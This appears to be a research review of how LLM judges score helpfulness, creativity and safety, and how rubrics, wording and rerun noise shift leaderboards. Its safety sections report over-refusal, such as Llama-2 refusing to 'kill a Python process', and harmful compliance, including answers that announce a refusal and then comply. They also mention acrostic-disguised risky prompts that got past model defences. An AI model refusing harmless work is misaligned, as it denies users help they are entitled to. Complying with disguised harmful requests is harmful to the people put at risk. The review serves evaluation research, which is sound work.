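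LLM judges can still disagree with people when creativity is split into narrower criteria. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an LLM judge's scores with human ones on 11 subjective qualities of stories written by people. Only elaboration, meaning how fully a story develops its ideas, had a rank correlation above 0.30. The correlation for surprise was 0.01, so a leaderboard column based on that judge's surprise scores would have been almost useless for predicting which stories people found surprising.

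Some narrow criteria also fail to separate the models. Bhat and colleagues used GPT-4o to score lists of new uses for everyday objects on several aspects of creativity. Nearly every model got the maximum of 5 for the number of ideas and for their range, so neither score could affect the ranking. Originality did separate the models, with averages from 2.95 to 4.35, but the resulting order correlated at only 0.33 with the professionals' ranking on marketing tasks.

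LLM judges do better on some comparisons. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two research proposals was more original in 43 of 60 cases (about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing). The sample is small, and each pair compared a model's proposal with a reference proposal rather than with another model's, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 could rank closely matched models.

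A more structured measure can also make scores depend less on which model is the judge. *CREATE* (2026) tests whether models can find varied chains of association between concepts. Its structured creativity measure was more stable across three judge models than a score from prompting a judge to rate creativity. This approach suits tasks with countable parts, such as links between concepts, and would be harder to apply to a poem.

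### When separate scores change the order

Separate scores are most likely to reorder models when the models have opposite strengths and the judge can detect those strengths. Wu and Aji's answer types met both conditions on accuracy. The designer also has to weight the criteria differently from the judge, because combining the scores with the judge's effective weights would mostly reproduce its overall verdicts.

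When some models are much better than others at everything, scoring each criterion separately mostly produces the same ranking. A strong halo effect, where the judge's general impression of an answer shapes every score, has the same result among closely matched models, even though a small lead on one criterion could otherwise decide their order. A designer can check for a halo effect by altering answers. For example, replacing an original slogan with a cliché that fits the product equally well should lower the creativity score and leave relevance unchanged. If both scores fall by similar amounts, they are measuring the same general impression.

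None of these experiments compares a ranking of ordinary chat models based on separate helpfulness, relevance and creativity scores with one based on overall verdicts. The closest ones merge relevance into helpfulness or creativity into style. It is therefore still unknown how often scoring the three separately would change a leaderboard.

A judge that sees one answer at a time can't measure how much a model's answers vary, whatever rubric it uses. Bhat and colleagues measured this by generating ten responses from each model to every request and comparing them with a text-comparison program. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two most varied models, yet it ranked near the bottom in the professionals' judgments of campaign ideas. Someone who wants ten different ideas would therefore choose a different model from someone who wants one good idea.

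## What changes when safety is a criterion

An answer that does what the user asked can score well on helpfulness, relevance and creativity at once, but safety sometimes requires an assistant to withhold what the user wants. A safety criterion therefore affects a ranking mainly through requests that some models fulfill and others refuse, and its effect depends on whether it favors fulfilling or refusing them.

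### Four meanings of a safety criterion

Published rubrics and benchmarks use at least four different tests of whether a model handles a risky request well:

- Some penalise harmful content. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, do this in a benchmark of Chinese questions. They label the answer, however dangerous the question, so a clean refusal and a safe redirection both count as safe. A faithful translation of a harmful text counts as unsafe because it reproduces the harm.
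- Some reward refusal. In SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests, an answer is unsafe if it complies.
- Some reward partial help. The five-criterion template of Feuer and colleagues tells the assistant to answer only the safe parts of a dangerous request.
- Some penalise over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Llama-2 declined that one because it could not help to harm "any living being, including a Python process".

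Suppose a user writes, "I've locked myself out of my flat. How do I pick the lock?" A full answer names the tools and describes each step. A partial answer suggests calling the landlord or a locksmith and explains what proof of address the user may need, but doesn't describe how to pick the lock. A refusal says, "I can't help with that." A judge gives the three answers 9, 6 and 1 out of ten for helpfulness, scores safety on the same scale and averages the two scores. The table shows the averages, with invented safety scores in brackets.

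| Rubric | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 9 | 6 | 1 | Full answer |
| Helpfulness, and penalise harmful content | 5.5 (2) | 8 (10) | 5.5 (10) | Partial answer |
| Helpfulness, and reward refusal | 4.5 (0) | 5 (4) | 5.5 (10) | Refusal |
| Helpfulness, and reward safe partial help | 5.5 (2) | 8 (10) | 2.5 (4) | Partial answer |
| Helpfulness, and penalise over-refusal | 9.5 (10) | 6 (6) | 0.5 (0) | Full answer |

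The full answer, the partial answer and the refusal each win under at least one rubric. The partial answer wins under two of them. The refusal ties with the full answer under the one that penalises harmful content, and comes last under the one that rewards safe partial help.

The result also depends on what the judge counts as harmful. The full answer's safety score of 2 in the second row assumes that the judge counts lock-picking instructions as harmful. Another judge might give it an 8 on the grounds that most people who ask are locked out and the instructions are easy to find. The full answer would then average 8.5 and win, with no change to the rubric. Any safety score above 7 would put it ahead of the partial answer.

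Rewarding partial help may affect few verdicts, because models seldom give it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 recent models. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partially with 4%. But the paper counts an answer as partial compliance only if it delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for, so the locksmith answer would count as non-compliance that offers an alternative.

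Some models announce a refusal and then comply. A judge that checks for cautious phrases can reward such answers by mistake. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) gives an example from tests in Telugu, where a user asked how to launch a deepfake advertisement featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model described the procedure step by step and added a short section on ethics. The LLM judge rated the answer acceptable because it discussed ethics.

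### How people and LLM judges rate refusals

Most of the evidence on what people think of refusals comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons in which users had asked a single question and chosen between two answers. A classifier sorted the answers by type and was right about 88% of the time on a test set. Ethical refusals cite harm, law or propriety, while technical refusals cite a limitation, such as having no access to live data.

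In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. The judges used the prompt format from MT-Bench, whose general rubric doesn't mention safety. The table gives wins, ties and losses as percentages.

| Answer type | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36 / 31 / 33 | 46 / 9 / 44 | 50 / 3 / 47 |
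| Ethical refusal | 8 / 41 / 51 | 31 / 19 / 50 | 27 / 15 / 58 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 39 / 46 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 24 / 9 / 66 |

Ethical refusals won more than three times as often with the LLM judges as with users, which Pasch calls a moderation bias. But part of the gap arises because users declared far more ties. GPT-4o ruled against ethical refusals about as often as users did. If a tie counts as half a win, the judges are still more lenient than users, but by much less than the raw win rates suggest. Ethical refusals then score about 29% with users, 35% with Llama 3 and 41% with GPT-4o, while normal answers score 51% or 52% with all three.

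That leniency doesn't extend to technical refusals, which score 36% with users, 34% with GPT-4o and 29% with Llama 3 when ties count as half a win. A general preference for short or cautious answers would have raised the scores of both types of refusal. After adjusting for length and similarity to the question, Pasch still estimates that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, compared with 23 with Llama 3 and 12 with GPT-4o. The likely cause is that developers train these models to favor ethical refusals, but the study didn't test this.

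Safety can therefore affect a ranking even when the rubric leaves it out, since the judge may still give some credit for refusing. The effect is small on ordinary questions because ethical refusals are rare, making up only 2.7% of the Arena answers. Suppose a model declines 5% of a benchmark's questions on ethical grounds and otherwise matches a rival that declines none. At the average scores above, refusing lowers its win rate by about 1.2 percentage points when users judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o does. If a new safety criterion made GPT-4o prefer all of those refusals, the model's win rate would rise by about 3 points. That could change the order of models with similar scores, but not of models far apart. On a set of dangerous questions, the same criterion could decide the whole ranking.

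A direct test would judge the same answers with and without a safety criterion, keep everything else fixed, and compare the two rankings. Neither of Pasch's papers does this, nor do the experiments on criteria by Feuer, Cao and their colleagues. The 3-point figure is calculated from average scores, and real judges might respond more weakly.

Users penalized refusals less when the request was clearly harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as violence and illegal activity, flagged 30% of the questions that drew an ethical refusal. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged questions and 7% on the rest, which included jokes and cheating in video games. The win rate was 15% for requests about illegal activity but 5% for those about violence. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, perhaps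 because longer refusals give reasons or suggest alternatives.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study with 480 participants, direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the answer, while the user's intent explained 0.04%. A rubric that rewards safe partial help therefore matches these participants' views better than one that rewards refusal.

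Refusals can also affect what users do next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched chat logs for near-identical risky requests that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Whether the model refused depended partly on chance in its sampling, so the comparison resembles an experiment. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. One of them, for GPT-3.5-Turbo, had a positive estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users repeating the refused request, so another message isn't always a sign of satisfaction.

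People may even prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

Users are still not the right judges of safety. Someone who wants help with a fraud will rate a refusal badly, and the victim doesn't get to rate the response. A user who doesn't notice that a model invented an answer may be pleased with it. User ratings are better evidence about over-refusal, because most of the harm falls on the person asking.

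### Whether judges follow a new safety definition

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rubric can change what LLM judges rate as safe. Of the 13 judges tested, ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three were trained specifically to classify unsafe text.

The main test set contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators had recorded whether each request touched on misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, or violence and hate, and how severe it was. With those labels, the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any definition built from the same categories. They gave the judges five prompts:

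- The base definition resembles the policies of large AI companies. Neutral information about most of the categories is safe, and more serious content is unsafe.
- The first variant makes any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe.
- The second variant makes any mention of any category unsafe. Even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" becomes an unsafe request.
- A control definition makes only ball sports unsafe.
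- The last prompt gives no definition at all.

Alloula and colleagues then measured steerability, the share of verdicts that change when the definition does:

$$\text{Steer}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i \mid s') \neq f_j(x_i \mid s)\}$$

Here *f<sub>j</sub>*(*xᵢ* | *s*) is judge *j*'s verdict on request *xᵢ* under definition *s*, and *s′* is the new definition. The term in the sum is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't, and *N* is the number of requests.

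To follow the two variants, the judges would have had to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5% on average. That 5% includes any changes in the wrong direction, so the share of correct changes may be even smaller. Accuracy was up to 0.15 lower with the variants than with the base definition. Removing the base definition changed accuracy by only about 0.02, evidently because the judges had learned something close to it in training. A test that used only that definition would have made them appear to follow instructions.

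The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with their existing views. Most correctly classified every text in a set about sports under the ball-sports definition. Some had trouble applying the same definition to dangerous material, which it counts as safe. Cohere's small model Tiny Aya and the Claude models got 15% to 45% of these items wrong, and two of the specialised safety judges also did poorly.

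Changing the labels increased steerability more than any explanation of the policy did. When the researchers asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe" and removed every reference to safety, steerability under the two variants more than doubled. The categories and rules were the same, so the judges hadn't simply misunderstood them. They seem to have learned a meaning of "safe" in training that competes with the one in the prompt. A designer with an unusual policy might therefore do better to ask whether an answer belongs to a described class than whether it is safe.

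New facts were easier to convey to the judges than new rules. The researchers also wrote 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which were unlikely to be in most of the judges' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

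Judges that responded more to one variant also tended to respond more to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. But how much a judge responded had no consistent relationship with its accuracy on the base definition. Choosing the judge that agrees best with human labels, as most designers do, therefore doesn't ensure that it will follow a different policy.

In the main tests, judges classified users' requests, whereas a leaderboard's judges assess answers. Alloula and colleagues report consistent results for answers, but they didn't rank chat models. A judge that keeps its usual definition of safety when given a new one distorts a ranking only if the models handle the redefined content differently. Suppose the designer of a children's app defines any sexual content as unsafe. Asked about puberty, one model answers in neutral medical terms and another suggests asking a parent or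 doctor. The second should win on safety under the app's policy, but a judge using its usual definition would call both answers safe, and the first may then win for being more informative.

### When only the wording changes

Judges that don't adjust to a new policy can still change their verdicts when an existing policy is reworded. *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested this on 520 answers about financial crime and regulation, which people had labelled safe or unsafe. Each judge saw the same answers with three different rubrics, while the rest of the prompt stayed fixed. The first rubric, in the style of the HarmBench benchmark, tests whether the answer carries out a particular harmful behaviour. The second, which follows Google's ShieldGemma safety classifier, tests whether the answer violates a stated policy. The third tests whether it helps an attacker reach a malicious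 goal in a regulated field.

| Judge | Accuracy, HarmBench style | Accuracy, ShieldGemma style | Accuracy, financial rubric | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 75.00% | 59.62% | 84.23% | 24.61 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.19% | 87.31% | 63.65% | 23.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.50% | 67.31% | 81.92% | 14.61 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 85.00% | 92.50% | 89.81% | 7.50 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.96% | 92.23% | 92.31% | 1.35 |

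Llama-Guard missed 27% of the unsafe answers with the first rubric, 16% with the second and 5% with the third. Its accuracy was lowest with the second rubric because of false alarms. The published figures imply that it flagged roughly three quarters of the safe answers with that rubric, compared with about a fifth with the first. A model that answers financial questions frankly would therefore look far more dangerous under the second rubric than under the first, even if it gave the same answers.

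Lim and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Eiras and colleagues, in which changing the style of the answers, rather than the wording of the rubric, moved the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 0.24. This figure is similar in size to the one for rubric wording but concerns a different weakness. Differences in wording can make two leaderboards disagree about the same answers, whereas a judge's sensitivity to style means that a model can improve its safety score by changing its tone.

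The three rubrics in the table aren't exact paraphrases. An answer could break a policy without helping an attacker, so some changes of verdict may be justified. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* separates justified changes from unjustified ones by comparing cosmetic rewrites of a policy with changes to what it permits. Its judges, which assess the actions of AI agents, reacted about as strongly to both. A change in a safety score after a rubric edit is therefore weak evidence that the judge understood the edit.

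Training can make a judge's verdicts more consistent across rubrics. Lim and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter judge first on one fixed rubric, then on a growing share of rubrics written for individual examples. Its accuracy stayed between 94.12% and 94.88% across the three rubrics. The order of training mattered, since mixing in the varied rubrics from the start had widened the range from 1.44 points to 3.60. gpt-oss-20B, which had no such training, was less stable by about three answers out of 520.

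Stability is also an incomplete test. The human labels were the same for all three rubrics, so a judge that ignored the rubric would have had a range of zero. Alloula and colleagues' test has the opposite flaw, because a judge that changed its verdicts at random would appear steerable. A designer who wants the written safety criterion to control the ranking has to check both that verdicts stay the same when the criterion is paraphrased and that the right verdicts change when its meaning changes.

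### One combined ranking or separate ones

A leaderboard can fold safety into its overall score or report it separately. The choice matters more when a model's helpfulness doesn't predict its safety, as Al Hasan and Biswas found in an audit of 21 models with downloadable weights. They measured each model's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, and its harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests it answers unsafely. The two rates had a correlation of −0.032, so models that refused fewer harmless requests tended to be neither safer nor less safe when given harmful ones.

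To see what a combined ranking does with such models, let *h* be the share of harmful requests in a test set. If each failure counts once, the overall error rate is

$$\text{error} = (1-h)\times\text{over-refusal rate} + h\times\text{harmful compliance rate}$$

The first two columns of figures below come from the audit's results on OR-Bench. The last two apply the formula to them.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Error if 1% of requests are harmful | Error if half are harmful |
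|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 11.0% | 5.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 40.4% | 26.2% |

When 1% of requests are harmful, DeepSeek-R1-7B ranks above Qwen-2.5-7B on the combined score, even though DeepSeek answered nearly 30% of harmful requests unsafely. When half the requests are harmful, Qwen ranks first and DeepSeek falls to fifth. A larger safety weight or a minimum safety score could correct the first ranking, but readers would still need the separate safety figures to know how dangerous each model was.

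A safety score based on refusals alone fails in a different way, by rewarding models that refuse harmless requests. Airavata, an Indian model, gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful requests in the audit, but such a score would rank it as the safest because it refused far more harmless requests than any other model.

Counting only harmful answers is better, but it doesn't penalise a model for being useless, so a program that refused everything would get a perfect score. Five models in the audit gave no harmful answers on OR-Bench, so this measure would rank them equally, even though their over-refusal rates ranged from 0.17% for Qwen-2.5-32B to 10.38% for Llama-2-7B.

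Most of the audited models are small, and all are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The table shows that the two failures can occur separately, but it is little help in judging which current model is safest. More recent models also differ. Yang and colleagues tested four large Chinese models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that between 0.93% and 3.35% of their answers to plainly worded risky questions were unsafe. When the researchers disguised the same risks, for example by hiding them in acrostics, the range rose to 11.68% to 30.05%. A safety ranking thus depends heavily on how far its questions are designed to get past a model's defences.

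The choice of harmless questions also affects which model refuses more often. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B had a refusal rate of 11.12%, compared with 4.62% for the European model Teuken-7B. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B had the lower rate, at 4.22% compared with 11.11%.

Separate columns also aren't equally reliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, label the answers. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to prompts about demographic groups, one judge labeled 0.11% harmful and the other 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave indirect help or mixed help with warnings, and the four meanings of a safety criterion also diverge on those answers.

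The published hand check of such cases doesn't show which judge to trust. One of the researchers labelled 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly sided with Llama in 47 and with Qwen in 41. Those figures can't both be right, because each label can match only one of two conflicting verdicts. Yang and colleagues compared seven safety judges on disguised questions and found that none was best at both catching unsafe answers and avoiding false alarms.

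Separate scores for helpfulness, harmful compliance and over-refusal let people weigh each one according to how they will use the model. A children's tutoring service and a team of security researchers, for example, should weigh harmful answers and refusals differently, but a single score imposes the same trade-off on both. A single ranking is still useful because anyone choosing a model eventually has to weigh everything together. Helpfulness scores should also be reported with refusal rates, because judges like GPT-4o give ethical refusals more credit than users do, even when the rubric never mentions safety.

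## How far rankings move beyond the noise of repeated judging

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same two answers even when its prompt is unchanged. A test of a new rubric therefore also needs to measure test–retest disagreement, the share of verdicts that change when the same judge compares the same answers again with the same rubric. Changes under the new rubric are evidence of its effect only if they exceed that share.

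A judge's verdicts can change between runs without changing a model's score, and the score can change without changing the model's rank. Suppose the judge prefers a model's answer to one question in the first run but calls a tie in the second. If the verdict on another question changes from a tie to a win, the model's score stays the same. If the score does change, the model keeps its rank unless it moves past another model.

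Researchers usually try to prevent such variation by setting the judge's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. This often fails with models that run in the cloud. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) suggests that one cause is tiny rounding differences in the server's arithmetic, which depend on the other requests it is handling. If such a difference changes one word, the rest of the judge's reasoning can change too.

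### Eight versions of one judge prompt

In October 2026, Yorke measured the effects of rerunning a judge and of changing its instructions on the same answers. The answers came from GPT-4.1 mini, the candidate, and o3-mini, the baseline, on the 500 hard questions in Arena-Hard 2.0. GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders at temperature zero. Yorke varied three parts of the prompt, which gives eight setups:

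- **Criteria:** Arena-Hard's original ones or the accuracy-first rubric.
- **Output:** reasoning followed by a verdict label, or the label alone.
- **Task description:** none, or a sentence saying that the question comes from a coding-assistance task.

The default setup used the original criteria, reasoning and no description. Yorke ran it three times and each of the other seven setups twice, making 17 runs on one day.

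Each verdict became a number from −2 (the baseline is significantly better) to 2 (the candidate is significantly better). A positive average over the two orders counted as a win for the candidate, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The candidate's score was 50 plus 25 times its mean verdict over all questions, so 50 means the two models did equally well.

To find the effect of new instructions, Yorke subtracted the average test–retest disagreement of the two setups:

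$$\text{excess} = D(\text{new},\text{default}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,D(\text{new},\text{new}) + D(\text{default},\text{default})\,]$$

*D* is the share of questions on which two runs give different outcomes. For the accuracy-first criteria, the excess is 26.9 − (19.3 + 21.2)/2, or about 6.7 percentage points.

| Setup | Score change from default | Outcomes that differ from default | Own test–retest disagreement | Excess (points) |
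|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy-first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy-first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy-first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

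The accuracy-first criteria changed more verdicts than an unchanged rerun did, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 9.1 points for the difference. But an unchanged rerun would produce about three quarters as many changes as a researcher would have seen in a single comparison. The effect on the score could be zero, with an interval from −1.90 to +0.95.

Most changes were into or out of a tie. The winner reversed on 2.0% of questions when the default setup ran again and on 5.1% when the accuracy-first criteria replaced the original ones. Across all 17 runs, 131 of the 496 questions with complete verdicts kept the same outcome.

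The label-only setup had a much larger effect, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, which pulls scores towards 50. But if the extra ties had replaced wins and losses in equal proportion, GPT-4.1 mini's score would have fallen by only about one point, so the new instructions evidently hurt it more than they hurt o3-mini.

Part of the label-only excess also comes from steadier verdicts. If the default judge calls a question a win half the time and a tie half the time, and the new setup always calls it a tie, the two setups disagree in 50% of comparisons. Their average test–retest disagreement is 25%, so the excess is 25 points, even though the default judge was already as likely to call a tie as a win. Measured against the default's test–retest disagreement alone, the label-only excess falls to 20.5 points and the accuracy-first excess to 5.7.

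The coding description was correct for 253 questions and wrong for the other 247, which were about mathematics. Its excess was 5.5 points on the mathematics questions and 2.2 points on the coding questions, where it could be due to chance.

One programming question shows how a single comparison can mislead. Yorke ran both programs on the three examples in the question, and o3-mini's passed all of them while GPT-4.1 mini's failed all of them. In May, the default judge gave the failing program a decisive win, while the accuracy-first judge preferred the working one. When Yorke reran the default judge in August, it also preferred the working program, so the May results are weak evidence that the new rubric made the difference.

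### How opposite changes cancel

Between the first two default runs, 105 questions changed outcome. Of these, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, a net shift of seven towards GPT-4.1 mini. If each question had moved by one label in both orders, the score would have risen by 7 × 25/497, or about 0.35 points. If all 105 had moved the same way, it would have changed by 5.3 points. The actual difference was 1.2 points rather than 0.35 because verdicts can move by more than one label and can become stronger or weaker without changing the winner.

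The questions that changed were mostly close calls. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when the default judge had called a tie in a separate run, compared with 5.5% when it had strongly preferred one answer in both orders.

Yorke compared GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, whose published scores are nearly equal, so close calls were common. Verdicts would probably change less often for a pair with a clear favourite. The experiment covers only coding and mathematics questions, so it can't show how a new rubric affects verdicts on creative writing or risky requests.

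Each setup also changes several instructions at once. The accuracy-first version drops the step in which the judge writes its own answer. Under the original criteria, the label-only version drops that step too, along with the instruction to correct mistakes. Yorke's results therefore can't show which instruction caused a change.

### From a changed score to a changed rank

A one-point difference in score can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke placed each of the three default runs among Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, using the benchmark's own scoring method. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, because several neighbouring models had scores within about two points of each other. The verdicts on the other models stayed fixed. If the judge had repeated those too, the neighbours' scores would also have moved a little, and the ranks could have varied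 more.

Yorke reports no ranks for the other seven setups. Finding them would require judging all 28 models with each new prompt. The label-only setup lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by about four points, but if it lowered every candidate's score by the same amount, their order would stay the same. The score changed little under the accuracy-first criteria, but the model's rank could still have changed, because the interval for that score change includes shifts large enough to move it past several neighbours.

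Ayyagari reran whole leaderboards without changing the rubric or the answers. Four judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models, each compared ten candidate models with a baseline ten times on the original Arena-Hard questions. Three of the judges did the same on AlpacaEval 2.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two Arena-Hard runs | Pairs of runs with a different top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 0% |
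| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 53% |

Haiku, the steadiest judge, almost never changed a verdict, but its top five still varied because the candidates in fifth and sixth place were so close that a few changes were enough to swap them. They tied in three of the ten runs, so the table gives a range. Gemini changed far more verdicts, but its top five stayed the same. On AlpacaEval, two Llama models further down Gemini's ranking swapped places in four of its ten runs. No judge's top model changed between runs.

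The highest rate in any of these tests was 9.7%, for Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval, less than half of Yorke's 21.2%. Yorke's models were more closely matched, and each of Yorke's outcomes combined two verdicts, so a change in either verdict could change the outcome. Yorke suspects that the output format matters most, because the label-only setups were about as stable as Ayyagari's judges. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote explanations before giving their verdicts, so the format can't fully account for the difference.

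### Rewording without changing the criteria

If changing the prompt alters a judge's decisions more than repeating the same prompt does, the new prompt had an effect, but that effect may come from its wording rather than its criteria. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of wording alone. They gave 25 judges two versions of an instruction that asked for the same decision in different words, such as "accurate" instead of "factually correct". They also repeated each version unchanged and subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself from its disagreement between the two versions.

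| Task | Extra verdicts changed by rewording (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the better of two chat answers | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

The averages leave out judges that disagreed with themselves on more than 10% of the items in a task. Because judges from the same company tend to judge in similar ways, the researchers also grouped the judges by developer. After this adjustment, only the effects on coherence and truth were clearly above two points, the smallest effect the researchers had defined as practically important.

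For chat answers, different wording with the same meaning changed 4.5 points more verdicts than a rerun did, while in Yorke's result the accuracy-first criteria changed 6.7 points more than a rerun. The studies used different judges and answers, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong. Still, much of the accuracy-first effect could come from the change in wording, since safety judges also changed their verdicts when researchers reworded a policy. Running a paraphrase of the original Arena-Hard prompt on the same 500 questions would help separate the effect of wording from the effect of the criteria.

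Bellibatlu and colleagues measured only whether verdicts agreed, so their results show nothing about scores or ranks.

### One clause about rounding

A small edit to a rubric can also reorder a leaderboard, at least when the models are close and the judge is weak. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. For 344 of the questions, the judge, a 3.8-billion-parameter model called phi4-mini, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. A program scored the other 62, which were yes-or-no questions.

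The rubric accepted numbers within 1% of the reference. Pall then judged the same answers with a tolerance of 0.1% and with no allowance for rounding. These are the scores and ranks of five of the models:

| Model | No rounding | Within 0.1% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.80% (1st) | 95.81% (tied 1st) | 93.10% (6th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.57% (tied 2nd) | 95.07% (tied 4th) | 94.83% (1st) |
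| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 95.57% (tied 2nd) | 94.58% (6th) | 92.36% (tied 7th) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 94.33% (7th) | 93.60% (7th) | 88.67% (11th) |
| Mistral-7B | 89.41% (11th) | 88.92% (11th) | 91.38% (9th) |

Pall reports that LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 3rd to 10th, because it gives tied models the same rank and the next model the following number. With each tied model counted separately, LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 7th to 11th.

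Eleven of the 12 models scored lower with the 1% clause than without any allowance, and LLaMA-3.3-70B lost a net 23 correct answers. This is odd because a number that matches the reference exactly is also within 1% of it, so the looser rule should never turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. Evidently, either the judge responded to the edited text in some way other than applying a looser rule, or its verdicts varied between runs.

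Pall reports no unchanged rerun for this test, so we don't know how much of the result is random. The random part may be small, because Pall ran phi4-mini on a local computer, and Yorke cites earlier work in which locally run judges didn't vary at temperature zero. The judge was also error-prone. Pall checked 174 answers on which phi4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed, and agreed with phi4-mini on only 43% of them. A stronger judge might apply the same clause correctly and produce a steadier ranking.

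### More detailed prompts and stricter judges

A prompt can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes while its accuracy stays almost the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. Each judge received the right answer and one of three prompts: a minimal instruction, some guidance with four examples, or detailed rules with more examples. They also varied how much the judges reasoned, for a total of 60 designs.

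Average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design fell below 92.7%. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, fell from 81.3% with the minimal prompt to 52.4% with the long one.

A judge of average accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 answers. With leniency of 81.3%, it accepts about 17 wrong answers and rejects about 4 right ones, which raises the candidate's measured accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. With leniency of 52.4%, it accepts about 11 wrong answers and rejects about 10 right ones, so the errors nearly cancel. Two leaderboards with equally accurate judges could therefore show different scores for the same answers.

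All 600 answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the experiment does not rank candidate models. A stricter prompt would change such a ranking only if it affected some models more than others, for example those whose wrong answers look nearly right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report ranks only for the judges, from a separate task in which judges rated the tone of sentences.

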